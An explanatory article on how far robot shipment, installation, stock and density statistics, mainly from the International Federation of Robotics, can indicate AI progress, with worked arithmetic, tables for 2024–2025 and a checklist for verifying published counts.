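# Robot and device shipments as indicators of AI progress

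## What robot and device counts are, and what they are asked to show

Robot and device counts measure how many machines manufacturers ship, how many their customers put into service, and how many remain in use. Trade associations and research groups compile them, largely from what manufacturers report. The counts began as market information for the robot industry. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use them as indicators of things that are harder to observe, such as how far AI has come or how deeply it is changing the economy.

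*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a long slide report by the American venture capital firm BOND, uses robot counts this way. One slide compares factory robots in China with those in the rest of the world under a title that begins "China AI = Industrial Robot Installed Base Higher". The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, by way of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of data on AI. BOND's opening overview places a related robot chart under threats to AI companies' revenue, one of which is "China's Rise".

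The title confuses the installed base, meaning every robot in service, with the number of robots newly installed in a single year. The chart's label, "Number of Industrial Robots Installed", is the AI Index's wording for the second quantity. China installed more new robots than the rest of the world combined in 2023, with 51.1% of the total, but it has less than half of the robots in service. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports 2,027,000 working robots in China in 2024, about 43% of a world total of 4,664,000. The equals sign is a bigger problem than this confusion, because the figures do not separate robots that run on AI from robots that repeat a fixed program.

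BOND took its data from a source that already treats robots as part of AI's development. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a section on robot deployments in its chapter on the economy, and introduces robotics there as "one form of AI's economic integration" in industrial settings. One of the report's headline findings, reproduced in AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), is about the contest between American and Chinese AI models. It credits China with the lead in publications, citations, patents and industrial robot installations, as if all four measured the same kind of strength.

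Robot counts are a doubtful measure of a country's standing in AI. Stanford HAI reports in the same chapter that private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times larger in the United States than in China, and that China installed 8.6 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. The investment figure leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so the real gap in money is narrower. Even so, using both figures to measure national standing in AI gives opposite rankings.

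Our World in Data, an online publisher of charts on global trends, republishes the IFR figures within its "Artificial Intelligence" topic. The notes to its *Annual industrial robots installed in top five countries* (2025) presented robots that run on AI software as a sign of how AI is "being applied in the real world". The remark fits those robots, but the chart counted all industrial robots. By April 2026 the notes to *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) no longer included the remark, though the chart remained under AI. An earlier news piece looking back on the 2010s, Tech Brew's *AI and Robotics Made 10 Years of Steady Gains*, also set a chart of robot installations beside an account of progress in deep learning.

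A robot count can serve as evidence of capability, deployment or economic transformation, and these publications don't keep the three separate. Capability is what an AI system or robot can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is the use of a capability outside tests, measured in units, users, hours or tasks. Economic transformation is a large change in output, productivity or employment that a technology causes. BOND's label suggests capability, or at least national prowess. "Economic integration" and "applied in the real world" are claims about deployment that also slightly suggest transformation. Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for the next. For example, the AI Index chapter that reports a record number of working robots also describes the evidence on AI and productivity in whole economies as "early and mixed".

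### From a better model to a changed economy

Several things have to happen before an advance in AI changes the economy. Researchers train a better model, and engineers build it into a robot that does something useful at a price customers will pay. Customers order the robots, factories make them, and the customers put them to work. If the robots do enough work, the effect appears in output, productivity or employment.

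better model → useful robot → order → factory output → work done → economic change

A count of shipments or installations measures the output of robot factories and, more loosely, the orders behind it. These are in the middle of the chain, so earlier and later steps have to be inferred, and the inference can fail at any step.

Production of humanoids, robots with a human-like form, has been doubling about every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Yet most current humanoids can do little useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Growth in units therefore does not mean growth in useful robots, though it is some evidence of what investors and laboratories expect.

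Robot shipments can lag behind progress in AI. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They point out that new factories would have to be built and that suppliers could not yet make enough parts. Shipments would therefore stay close to their previous trend for a while. Orders can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. Robotic arms, a mature product, entered a new wave of growth in the 2010s after a long plateau, which Denain and Rivière attribute to the expansion of Chinese manufacturing.

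Each robot that has left its maker adds one unit to the count, even if it is still in a warehouse or in the workshop of the firm that will fit it into a production line. A robot in use also counts as one unit, whether it works one shift or three.

A leading indicator moves before the thing of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Pram sales, for example, lag pregnancies by some months and lead school enrolment by some years. Robot shipments may similarly lag capability and lead economic change, but the inference is much safer for prams. Nearly every pram has a baby in it, and the time from birth to school is known. Nobody knows with similar certainty how long a factory takes to adopt a new kind of robot, or how many of the robots it buys will prove worth their price. Humanoid shipments may even lead capability, since people are buying humanoids in the hope of a capability that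 has not arrived.

### What the figures count

Shipments are units that leave a maker in a period, whether or not anyone puts them to work. Installations are new industrial robots put into service in a year, and they are IFR's main figure. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook, explains that IFR accepts shipment data where a supplier has nothing better, so some robots enter the figures before they are installed.

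Operational stock is the estimated number of robots in service at one time. For most countries, IFR calculates it by adding up the installations of the past twelve years, assuming that a robot stays in service for twelve years and then retires. The stock and the annual installations can give very different impressions of the same year. In 2024 the world installed 542,000 industrial robots, a rise of 0.2%, while the stock rose by 9%, from 4,282,000 to 4,664,000. The stock grows whenever new robots outnumber retiring ones, and by IFR's reckoning only about 160,000 retired that year. A writer could therefore describe 2024 as a boom by quoting the stock, or as stagnation by quoting the installations. The choice matters less for 2025, since IFR's *Press Releases* report growth in both, to more than 600,000 installations and a stock of 5 million.

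Robot density is the stock of robots divided by the size of the workforce, usually expressed as industrial robots in service per 10,000 manufacturing employees. China has the largest stock of any country and installs more robots each year than all other countries together, but IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) ranks it 19th in the world for 2025, with 193 robots per 10,000 employees. South Korea ranks first with 1,066, although it installed only about a tenth as many robots as China in 2024. Density is therefore the better measure of how far a country's factories have automated, while stock and annual installations are better measures of the size of its market.

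All these figures also depend on what counts as a robot. IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition with small changes. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that moves in three or more axes and works in industry. Müller explains that "automatically controlled" means the machine follows a task program instead of a person at a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that its motions can change without mechanical alteration, and "multipurpose" means that it can be mechanically altered for a different application. The definition generally excludes machines built for a single job, such as automated storage systems. It does not require machine learning, so an arm that has made the same weld since 2014 counts the same as one that recognises unfamiliar parts with a camera and a neural network.

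IFR sorts industrial robots by mechanical structure, customer industry and application, and has no category for AI. The AI Index separately counts collaborative robots, which can work alongside people. Their share of installations rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.6% in 2024. This is some evidence of how factories use robots, but a collaborative robot need not contain AI.

Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment. The service robot volume of IFR's *World Robotics* divides them by who can operate them. A professional service robot needs a trained operator and does commercial work such as transport, cleaning or hospitality. A consumer service robot, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner or lawnmower, can be operated without training. Medical robots are a separate category. When a wheeled platform carries a robot arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service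 robot, so adding the two totals counts the machine twice. Neither total includes military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles or most drones.

People who count humanoid robots disagree on whether a robot needs legs to qualify. IFR's scheme for sorting service robots by movement puts machines that roll and machines that walk in separate classes, so it would separate a human-like robot on wheels from one that walks. Two careful counts of humanoids for the same year can therefore differ.

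### Why a grand total says little

Denain and Rivière estimated world production of five types of robot in 2025. The shares in the last column are calculated from their estimates.

| Form | Units produced in 2025 | Share of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 0.03% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 0.2% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 1.1% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 66% |
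| Drones | about 16 million | 32% |

The five add up to nearly 50 million machines, but drones and wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuums, make up almost 99% of the total. The total would therefore hardly change if the forms that people usually connect with AI multiplied or disappeared. A tenfold increase in humanoid production would raise it by 0.3%, less than the rounding in the estimates for vacuums and drones. A 1% increase in wheeled robots would add 330,000 units, about twenty times the whole year's production of humanoids.

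IFR's own figures are similarly lopsided. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports almost 200,000 professional service robots sold in 2024, and EMSNow's reprint of that release puts consumer service robots at close to 20 million, or about a hundred for every professional one. Counts also differ on drones, which Epoch AI includes and IFR mostly excludes. A claim that "robot shipments" rose or fell therefore means very little unless the writer specifies which kind of robot was counted.

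### The case for counting, and the case against

Counts have some advantages as indicators. They cover physical objects that somebody paid for, and a large count is hard to fake. A company can stage a demonstration video in an afternoon, but to ship ten thousand robots it must find the parts, the factory and the customers, although giving a statistician a false figure is easier. Counts also allow comparison over three decades, which few other figures cited about AI do. Some of IFR's records go back to 1993, and their definitions have changed only modestly since then.

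Critics can object to that continuity, because a definition that fits the robots of 1993 cannot capture what AI has added since. IFR itself treats AI-driven robots as a departure from most of what it has been counting. In *China Makes "AI-Powered Robots" Core of New Five-Year Plan*, its president describes China as moving from traditional industrial automation towards robots integrated with AI. A large stock of robots also does not imply command of the AI inside them. China has the world's largest stock, but the China research institute MERICS found in *Embodied AI* that Chinese humanoid makers depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Robot counts also leave out AI that reaches its users as software or through the cloud, however much work it does.

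## How to find the counts and check them

BOND, the AI Index and Our World in Data all take their counts of industrial robots from IFR, so checking one of their figures means going back to IFR's press releases and the methods chapter of its yearbook, *World Robotics*. IFR publishes both on its website but sells the underlying database. The package that includes yearly installations and stocks from 1993 to 2025, by country, industry and application, costs €3,050.

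### How IFR builds its series

Most large makers of industrial robots report to IFR how many robots they installed each year, in which countries and industries, and for which tasks. IFR requires its member suppliers to report and invites all others to do so. National robotics associations in Japan, China, South Korea, North America and several European countries collect their own figures. According to Müller, IFR uses these to check the suppliers' reports and to fill in data for companies that did not report directly. He writes that the data cover "almost the whole population" of industrial robots. Outsiders can't verify this, because only IFR's statistical staff see the companies' reports.

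The Chinese figures in the series need the most caution. IFR gets the domestic installations of Chinese suppliers from the Chinese Robot Industry Alliance, which for legal reasons can report only on its own members. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in their home market in 2025, about a third of the world total. A Chinese maker outside the alliance is missing from the count unless it reports to IFR directly, and the published totals don't show how many robots this leaves out.

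It can also be hard to tell where and when a robot starts work. Many makers sell to resellers or to system integrators, which build robots into complete production cells. An integrator may build a welding cell in one country and export it to another, and a reseller may keep a robot in its warehouse until the following year. If the maker knows only where it sent the robot, IFR may count the robot in the wrong country or year. Müller warns that such errors carry over into the stock and into robot density. They can last for years, since IFR keeps each robot in the stock for twelve. The world total is less affected, because counting a robot in the wrong country doesn't change it.

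IFR doesn't disclose any figure based on fewer than four non-zero reports, so that nobody can work out one company's sales. If only three companies sold robots for metal casting in some country, IFR moves those robots to a broader class and prints a zero for metal casting. A zero in the detailed tables therefore doesn't always mean that no robots were sold, and a series for a small market can seem to stop and start as the number of suppliers changes.

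IFR does not count equipment that only loads a machine tool, places parts on circuit boards or handles finished chips, though people might call these machines robots. It does count the arms that move silicon wafers in chip factories, because they have their own control systems. An industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar appears in both the industrial and the service statistics. Starting with the 2024 data, IFR records such arms in a separate class, which makes the overlap easier to remove.

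The long series also has breaks, so a jump in it may come from a change in how robots were counted. The Japanese figures changed in definition and coverage between 2000 and 2001. Before 2004, the North American figures covered only members of the regional trade association, and IFR had no separate figures for the United States, Canada and Mexico until after 2010.

*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) describes these and other limits for researchers. IFR's industry classes do not match the international standard that statistical offices use, so economists have to convert between the two to compare robots with output or jobs in the same industry. The article provides a conversion table. It also measures how many robots the database assigns to no industry or application. Researchers have to drop these robots or guess where they belong. Schneider and Jurkat both have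 ties to the organizations behind the data, so the article is not an outside audit. Jurkat and colleagues' working paper (2021) lists Schneider at VDMA, the German association whose services company produces *World Robotics*, and IFR now lists Jurkat as its project manager for service robotics. These ties make them well informed about the data's flaws, but an independent check would need access that IFR does not give.

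### When the figures appear, and the totals for 2025

IFR collects each year's figures early in the following year and publishes the main results in September. A robot installed in January 2025 therefore first appeared in the published world total in September 2026, twenty months later. Some national figures come out sooner. In June 2026, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reported a preliminary 38,000 US installations, a rise of 11%. By September, IFR had revised the figure to almost 38,500 and the rise to 12%. This revision was small, but someone who compares a preliminary figure with a final one can mistake a revision for growth.

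IFR's September release gives only a round number for worldwide robot installations in 2025. *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE*, an article in the Italian trade publication Innovation Post, gives a more exact figure of over 603,000. That figure is consistent with IFR's other numbers. An 11% rise from 542,000 robots in 2024 gives about 602,000, and China's 354,000 robots, which IFR says are 59% of the total, imply a total of 600,000.

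| Market | Installations in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 603,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Robot installations rose 11% worldwide in 2025, but that figure describes very few countries because nearly all of the growth took place in China. Installations there rose by 59,000, from 295,000, while the world total rose by about 61,000. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and about 249,000 in 2025, an increase of less than 1%. Growth in the United States and India offset about half of the declines in Japan and Germany, and growth in other markets offset the rest.

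IFR also reports almost 250,000 professional service robots for 2025, 24% more than the year before, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. This figure is less reliable than the industrial one. For the previous edition, IFR (2025) invited more than 900 companies to report their sales and added data from its own desk research. In its catalogue, IFR describes the service robot statistics as "sample data" and notes that the sample's composition varies each year. IFR asks every company for two years of sales, so it can compare the same firms over time. The growth rate in one edition is therefore probably more reliable than one calculated from the totals in two editions.

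### How IFR estimates the robots in service

Nobody counts the working robots of the world one by one. The Japan Robot Association calculates the stock for Japan and reports it to IFR. For every other country, IFR applies its rule of a twelve-year service life. If I is the number of robots installed in a year and S the stock at its end, the stock for 2025 is

S(2025) = I(2025) + I(2024) + … + I(2014)

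A simpler form of the same rule needs only the previous year's stock:

S(2025) = S(2024) + I(2025) − I(2013)

The last term is the number of robots that reach the end of their twelve years. IFR rounds the 2025 stock to 5 million and reports growth of 9%. Growth of 9% from the 2024 stock of 4,664,000 gives about 5.08 million. Adding the 603,000 new robots to the 2024 stock gives 5,267,000, so about 183,000 robots must have retired. The true number could be anywhere from 160,000 to 207,000, because IFR rounds the growth rate to a whole percentage. The same calculation for 2024 gave about 160,000 retirements.

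The equation is only approximate for the world, because Japan's figure does not come from the twelve-year rule. An IFR release carried by Presseportal, a German press-release service, puts Japan's stock at 450,500 in 2024, nearly a tenth of the world's.

A full reconstruction requires installation counts for all twelve years, which are in the paid database, but the free figures allow a partial one. A China Daily article (2025) reports from IFR's data that installations passed 500,000 in each year from 2021 to 2024.

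| Year of installation | Robots in the 2025 stock |
|---|---|
| 2025 | about 603,000 |
| 2024 | 542,000 |
| 2021–2023 | more than 1,500,000 |
| 2014–2020 | at most about 2,440,000 |
| Total | about 5,080,000 |

More than half of the robots in the stock are less than five years old. The seven older yearly groups average at most about 350,000 robots each, far fewer than factories now install in a year. The stock keeps growing when installations are flat because each year a large new group replaces a small old one.

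A record stock is weak evidence that factories bought more robots than before. In 2026 the robots installed in 2014 drop out of IFR's stock. There were fewer than 271,000 of them, since China Daily reports that the 542,000 installed in 2024 were more than double the number a decade earlier. Installations could thus fall by more than half in 2026, from 603,000 to 271,000, without the stock shrinking. If installations instead stayed at 603,000 a year, the stock would climb to about 7.2 million by the end of 2036, when all twelve yearly groups would be the same size. That is 42% more robots in service without any growth in annual installations.

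All this depends on the rough assumption that a robot lasts twelve years. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that found the average robot might last closer to 15 years. Owners in Germany and the United States write robots off for tax after five or six years, though they can refurbish them and use them for longer. Müller expects some of the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five years. Our World in Data's *Total industrial robots in operation* (2025) adds that service life probably varies with industry, task and type of robot.

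The official stock could be far too high if cheap robots wear out quickly, but only slightly too low if robots are sturdy. With a service life of 15 years, the stock for 2025 would also include the robots from 2011, 2012 and 2013. The retirements worked out above suggest about 160,000 for 2012 and 183,000 for 2013, so if 2011 was similar, the stock would be about half a million larger, or 10%. With a life of five years, it would be a little over half of the published figure.

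Economists often assume that a fixed share of machines wears out each year. According to *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, IFR's stocks imply average rates of 4–7% a year between 1993 and 2019. The retirements estimated here come to a little under 4% of the stock in both 2024 and 2025. In a market that never grew, the twelve-year rule would retire a twelfth of the stock, or 8.3%, each year. The recent rate is lower because few robots reach twelve years old each year compared with the size of the stock, not because robots have become more durable.

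### How the number of workers moves robot density

Robot density is the robot stock divided by the number of manufacturing employees, so it can change a lot even when the stock does not. Employment data arrive late, and Müller explains that IFR often has to use preliminary figures or estimates and correct them later. Four successive editions of the density figures contain some large corrections.

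The 2022 figures come from I-Connect007's *Global Robotics Race*, which reprints IFR's announcement. The 2023 figures come from IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024).

| Year of data | South Korea | China | World | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,012 | 402 | 151 | I-Connect007; China from IFR |
| 2023 | 1,012 | 470 | 162 | IFR |
| 2024 | 1,220 | 166 | 132 | IFR |
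| 2025 | 1,066 | 193 | 152 | IFR |

China's published robot density fell from 470 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023 to 166 for 2024, and its world rank fell from third to 22nd, even though it had just installed a record number of robots. IFR attributes the drop to a switch to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and for 2025 it names the National Economic Census as the source. In the release that gives the figure of 166, IFR describes it as a 17% increase on the year before, so the revised figure for 2023 must be about 142.

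Dividing the stock by the density and multiplying by 10,000 gives the number of employees IFR used. China's stock of 2,027,000 robots and density of 166 imply about 122 million manufacturing employees in 2024. Subtracting 2024's 295,000 installations leaves at least 1,732,000 robots for 2023, which at a density of 470 implies only about 37 million employees. The new data therefore added about 85 million workers.

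The revision also lowered the world average. By the same method, IFR's world figures imply about 264 million employees in 2023 and 353 million in 2024, and China's revision accounts for nearly all of the 89 million increase. IFR then called its 2025 figure of 152 a "new peak", although it had called 162 a record two years earlier. Both claims can be true only if each refers to its own version of the series.

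Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who welcomed the correction to China's robot density as better data but expected it to force a rethink of the country's standing as a robot power. The earlier figure of 470, which appeared to show that China was more automated than Germany, rested on an error in the number of workers. As far as the published data show, the count of robots was sound throughout.

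South Korea's figures are more puzzling. Its robot density rose by 21% between the editions for 2023 and 2024, then fell by 13% in the next edition. IFR's latest release calls the country the "undisputed leader" but doesn't explain the fall. Innovation Post's table comparing the two years omits South Korea but includes the three countries ranked just below it.

A shrinking stock is an unlikely cause. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, so it had at least 186,000 in service at the end of 2024. For that stock to fall by 13% in a year with 30,000 new installations, more than 50,000 robots would have had to retire that year. They would all have entered service in 2013, and South Korea has averaged far fewer installations a year since 2019. If the stock did not change, the number of employees in the calculation rose by about 14%. Factories rarely hire that fast, so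 the most likely explanation is a revision of the employment data, though IFR has not confirmed it.

The world average robot density shows a similar but smaller discrepancy. It rose by 15% in 2025, from 132 to 152, while the stock of robots rose by only 9%. The implied number of employees therefore fell from about 353 million to 334 million. Either manufacturing employment fell by 19 million in a year, or IFR revised its data again.

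Density can also rise while a country buys fewer robots. Italy's rose from 237 to 246 in 2025, although its installations fell by 11%. Its factories were still adding robots faster than old ones were dropped from the count under the twelve-year rule, or employing fewer people, or both.

### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Estimates for humanoids differ far more than those for industrial robots. IFR counted them for the first time in 2026 and found about 7,000 sales worldwide in 2025 (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times). All About Industries cites Omdia, a British market research firm, which put deliveries at 13,317. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, estimated production at about 16,000. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) gives an estimate from Interact Analysis, another research firm, that more than 20,000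 were produced and only around 10% of those went into real-world applications.

| Reported by | Humanoids in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | about 2,000 | robots in real-world applications |
| The Straits Times | about 7,000 | sales for industrial and professional service use |
| All About Industries | 13,317 | deliveries |
| Denain and Rivière | about 16,000 | production |
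| Wang | more than 20,000 | production |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and both come from the same firm, so much of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts.

The best-known dispute is over whether a humanoid must have legs, but this can't explain why IFR's figure is so low, because IFR also accepts robots on wheels. Its *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form it sends to suppliers, requires a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and the ability to move on legs or wheels. IFR is strict in other ways. Its definition excludes remote-controlled robots, and its published total excludes consumer and military humanoids and counts medical robots separately. IFR also asks suppliers to count robots when they start productive work at the customer's site, and to report shipments only if they can't do this. Suppliers that follow this instruction would leave out robots that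 have been shipped but haven't started productive work.

The form also separates robots up to 140 centimetres tall from taller ones. This could become useful because a small classroom robot and a full-sized factory robot currently each count as one unit in most totals.

Timing alone can produce a large gap when a market grows this fast. Wang reports that production grew about tenfold in 2025, from fewer than 2,000 robots in 2024. If growth was steady and each robot reached its buyer two months after it was made, deliveries in 2025 would equal production in the twelve months to October, which is about a third lower than production in the calendar year. With more than 20,000 robots produced, roughly 13,600 would have been delivered, close to Omdia's 13,317. Both counts could therefore be right, though delay may not be the cause of the gap, since the two firms may also include different companies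 and models. For industrial robots, whose numbers grow by about a tenth a year, the same delay would change the total by less than 2%.

Figures for single companies provide another check. All About Industries, drawing on the Chinese portal Tencent Tech, reports that AgiBot delivered 5,168 humanoids, Unitree 4,200 and UBTech around 1,000. The total for these three Chinese makers is about 10,400, which is 78% of Omdia's world total and well above IFR's. If the company figures are right, IFR's count omits at least 3,400 of their robots. Some may have gone to consumers or other buyers that IFR leaves out, and the makers may not have reported others.

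Some companies may not report, because the survey is new and voluntary. IFR set a deadline of 9 March for the 2025 data but was still calling for submissions on 18 March (IFR 2026). Humanoid makers also have reasons to present themselves as large, and IFR tells them in its invitation that its statistics will help them in marketing and in negotiations with investors. IFR does not publish company rankings, so a maker gains little by exaggerating to IFR, but this safeguard does not apply to figures that companies give to the press.

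The growth a forecast implies also depends on the starting figure. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about 4.5 times Interact Analysis's production figure for 2025 and nearly 13 times IFR's sales figure. Neither ratio is a growth rate, because shipments, production and sales are different measures.

### A checklist for a published count

1. Find the organisation that did the counting, and read its own release. Copies often introduce mistakes. China Daily, for example, wrote that China's stock of 2,027,000 robots accounted for more than half of global demand. China's share of new installations was 54%, but its share of the stock was 43%.

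2. Establish which stage the figure measures: production, shipment, sale, installation or robots in service. If the source uses several of these words for one number, look for its methods page before using the number.

3. Read the definition, including the exclusions. For humanoids, check wheels, height, remote control, and consumer and military sales. For industrial robots, check whether someone has added service robots to the total, since some arms appear in both.

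4. Write down the year of the data as well as the year of publication. The report called *World Robotics 2026* describes 2025.

5. Calculate growth from figures in the same edition. If only separate editions are available, look for a note about revisions, and treat a sudden jump as a change in method until something else explains it.

6. Repeat the simple arithmetic. A country's installations divided by its share should give the world total, and last year's figure times the growth rate should give this year's. Differences of a percent or two usually come from rounding.

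7. For a stock, find the assumed service life and work out how many robots must have retired. For a density, work out the number of employees and compare it with the previous edition.

8. Check who supplied the data, whether they had to, and whether the same companies answered in both years.

9. Compare the total with what individual makers report. A company's audited accounts or stock-market filings are better evidence than its press statements, because false figures there can bring legal penalties. Revenue from robots divided by their average price gives a rough second estimate of units.

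10. Look for a second count that does not depend on the first. Two newspapers that both quote IFR are one source. If independent counts disagree and their definitions don't explain the gap, quote the range.

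## How to tell whether AI caused a change in shipments

Factories installed about 61,000 more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024. Better AI could have made robots useful to more buyers, but new car plants, tax breaks, falling prices or a shortage of workers could have produced the same rise. To tell these causes apart, analysts can split the change by country, customer industry, buyer's purpose and price, then check which parts fit what better AI would be expected to cause and which have another explanation.

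A model from labour economics helps to show where each cause comes in. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, treat production as a series of tasks. Machines can do the tasks up to a technical limit, θ, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. For a task within the limit, a firm uses a machine when

W / A > P

W is the wage of a production worker, A is the worker's productivity relative to a machine, and P is the price of using the machine. Better AI raises θ when it lets robots do tasks they could not do before, and lowers P when it makes robots quicker to program. Labour shortages raise W, while cheaper parts and subsidies lower P. A firm that builds a second factory also needs more robots, even if none of these quantities has changed.

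| Split the change by | Better AI would predict | Other causes would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Country | growth wherever factories can buy the same technology | growth where investment, subsidies or labour shortages have increased |
| Customer industry | growth where parts and tasks vary, as in food or small-batch metalwork | growth among established customers that are expanding |
| Buyer's purpose | purchases for productive work, then repeat orders | purchases for research, display or resale |
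| Price | more sales at a steady price | more sales because robots cost less |

Separating changes in price from changes in quantity requires the value of sales as well as the number of robots. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the latest year then available, gives about $31,000 per robot. Installations that year were 2% below their record, so a record value implies that the average price had not fallen since the peak. A similar calculation for 2025 would show whether buyers spent more or bought cheaper machines.

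### The rise of 2025 by country

The table below compares IFR's 2025 figures with the 2024 figures in its *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). The European Union's 2025 figure is an estimate based on Germany's installations, which were 41% of the EU total. Brazil's 2024 figure follows from its 38% growth rate.

| Market | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +59,000 |
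| United States | 34,200 | 38,500 | +4,300 |
| India | 9,100 | 10,500 | +1,400 |
| Brazil | 3,100 | 4,300 | +1,200 |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 30,000 | −600 |
| European Union | 67,800 | about 60,500 | −7,300 |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,200 | −8,300 |
| All other countries | about 58,000 | about 69,000 | +11,000 |
| World | 542,000 | 603,000 | +61,000 |

Total installations in the countries in the second-to-last row grew by about 20%, as fast as in China. IFR reports that companies are relocating factories in response to trade and industrial policy, which may explain some of this growth. In Brazil, car makers installed almost 2,100 robots, 212% more than the year before, which accounts for the country's entire increase. IFR thinks investment by Chinese car manufacturers was the most likely cause.

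This comparison depends on where factories use the robots rather than where suppliers make them. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that China became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time in 2025. Shipments by Chinese makers therefore increasingly reflect foreign demand too.

If better AI had driven the rise in robot installations, they should have risen in most countries with advanced factories. German and Japanese manufacturers can buy much the same cameras and software as Chinese ones, yet installations fell in the EU, Japan and South Korea. If better AI had raised demand everywhere by 0.8%, the growth rate outside China, it would explain about 2,400 of China's 59,000 additional robots.

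That estimate assumes that nothing else reduced installations outside China. European and Japanese demand might have fallen further without better AI, so the declines don't prove that AI had no effect. But AI can explain the gap between China and these markets only if Chinese factories were better able to use it.

China's rise in shipments could be the joint result of better AI and heavy investment in the equipment and skills needed to use it. A new technology often becomes profitable only after companies make complementary investments, such as in production lines with room for it and engineers who know how to install it. Junji Tsuda, then IFR's president, made a similar point in 2019 when he said that factories had begun to apply AI but "we need system integrators' involvement to accelerate the process" (Robohub, *2018 industrial robot sales barely eke out year-over-year gain*, 2019).

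Japan, Germany and South Korea make this reply less convincing because they have long experience with robots and plenty of people who can install them. They may have lacked new production lines in 2025. But a new car plant needs welding robots whether or not AI has improved, so expansion could explain most of China's rise by itself. The case for AI would be stronger if Chinese firms had used the additional robots for work that older robots could not do.

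### Which Chinese industries bought the robots

IFR (2026) gives robot installations and growth rates for China's three largest customer industries, from which the number of additional robots can be calculated.

| Customer industry in China | Installed in 2025 | Growth | Additional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | 44% | about 24,000 |
| Cars | 78,900 | 38% | about 21,700 |
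| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | 16% | about 13,300 |
| All others | about 100,000 | about 0% | about 0 |

The three industries account for the entire rise. Car and electronics makers bought many robots long before the current wave of AI, so ordinary expansion could explain the growth in their purchases at least as well as new technology could.

Growth in shipments to the metal and machinery industry is harder to interpret. Many metalworking firms make small batches, for which a robot that finds parts with a camera or is easy to reprogram would be especially useful. But IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) also reports that Chinese suppliers held 85% of this market, so a greater supply of local robots is another possible cause. Record-keeping may also explain part of the change. IFR's data include robots with no known customer industry, and if suppliers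 assigned more of these to metal and machinery in 2025, the data would overstate that industry's growth and understate growth elsewhere.

IFR believes that AI is widening demand for robots. In its September 2026 outlook, it argues that AI, machine vision and better sensors are increasing what robots can do, and that easier programming and integration make robots cheaper to deploy and open automation to new customers. In China, however, industries outside the three largest together bought about as many robots as in 2024, and they should have bought more if this wider demand had already been the main force there. IFR's forecast also puts most of the effect later, since in May 2026 it expected wide adoption of AI with traditional industrial robots "over the next five to ten years".

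A small increase in robot installations in the US food industry fits the AI explanation better. US car makers installed 13,500 robots in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before, and IFR attributes the country's recovery to the food industry and to sectors outside manufacturing. The food industry installed about 3,000 robots, up 30%. In IFR's announcement, Takayuki Ito, its president at the time, linked this increase to demand for flexible automation. Food varies in shape and size, so better vision should help robots handle it. But the increase was only about 700 robots, roughly 1% of the worldwide increase, and a shortage of food workers could also have caused it.

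### Why robot sales follow cars and phones

Robot sales can swing sharply when a few large customers change their investment plans. Installations rose by 30% in 2017 but, according to preliminary figures, by only 1% in 2018. Robohub attributes the slowdown to the main customers, the car and electronics industries. Car sales in China fell by 6% in 2018, their first decline in 28 years, and robot sales to the Chinese car industry fell by 15%. Smartphone sales fell by 5% worldwide, and robot sales to the electronics industry fell by 8%.

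Robot shipments rose 30% in 2017 but barely grew in 2018. Used as a measure of AI progress, these figures would wrongly suggest that AI research nearly stopped in 2018. Robot sales to makers of food, medicines, plastics and metals still grew at double-digit rates that year. Calculating growth again without sales to the car and electronics industries is therefore useful, because a change in what robots can do may appear first in industries that buy fewer robots.

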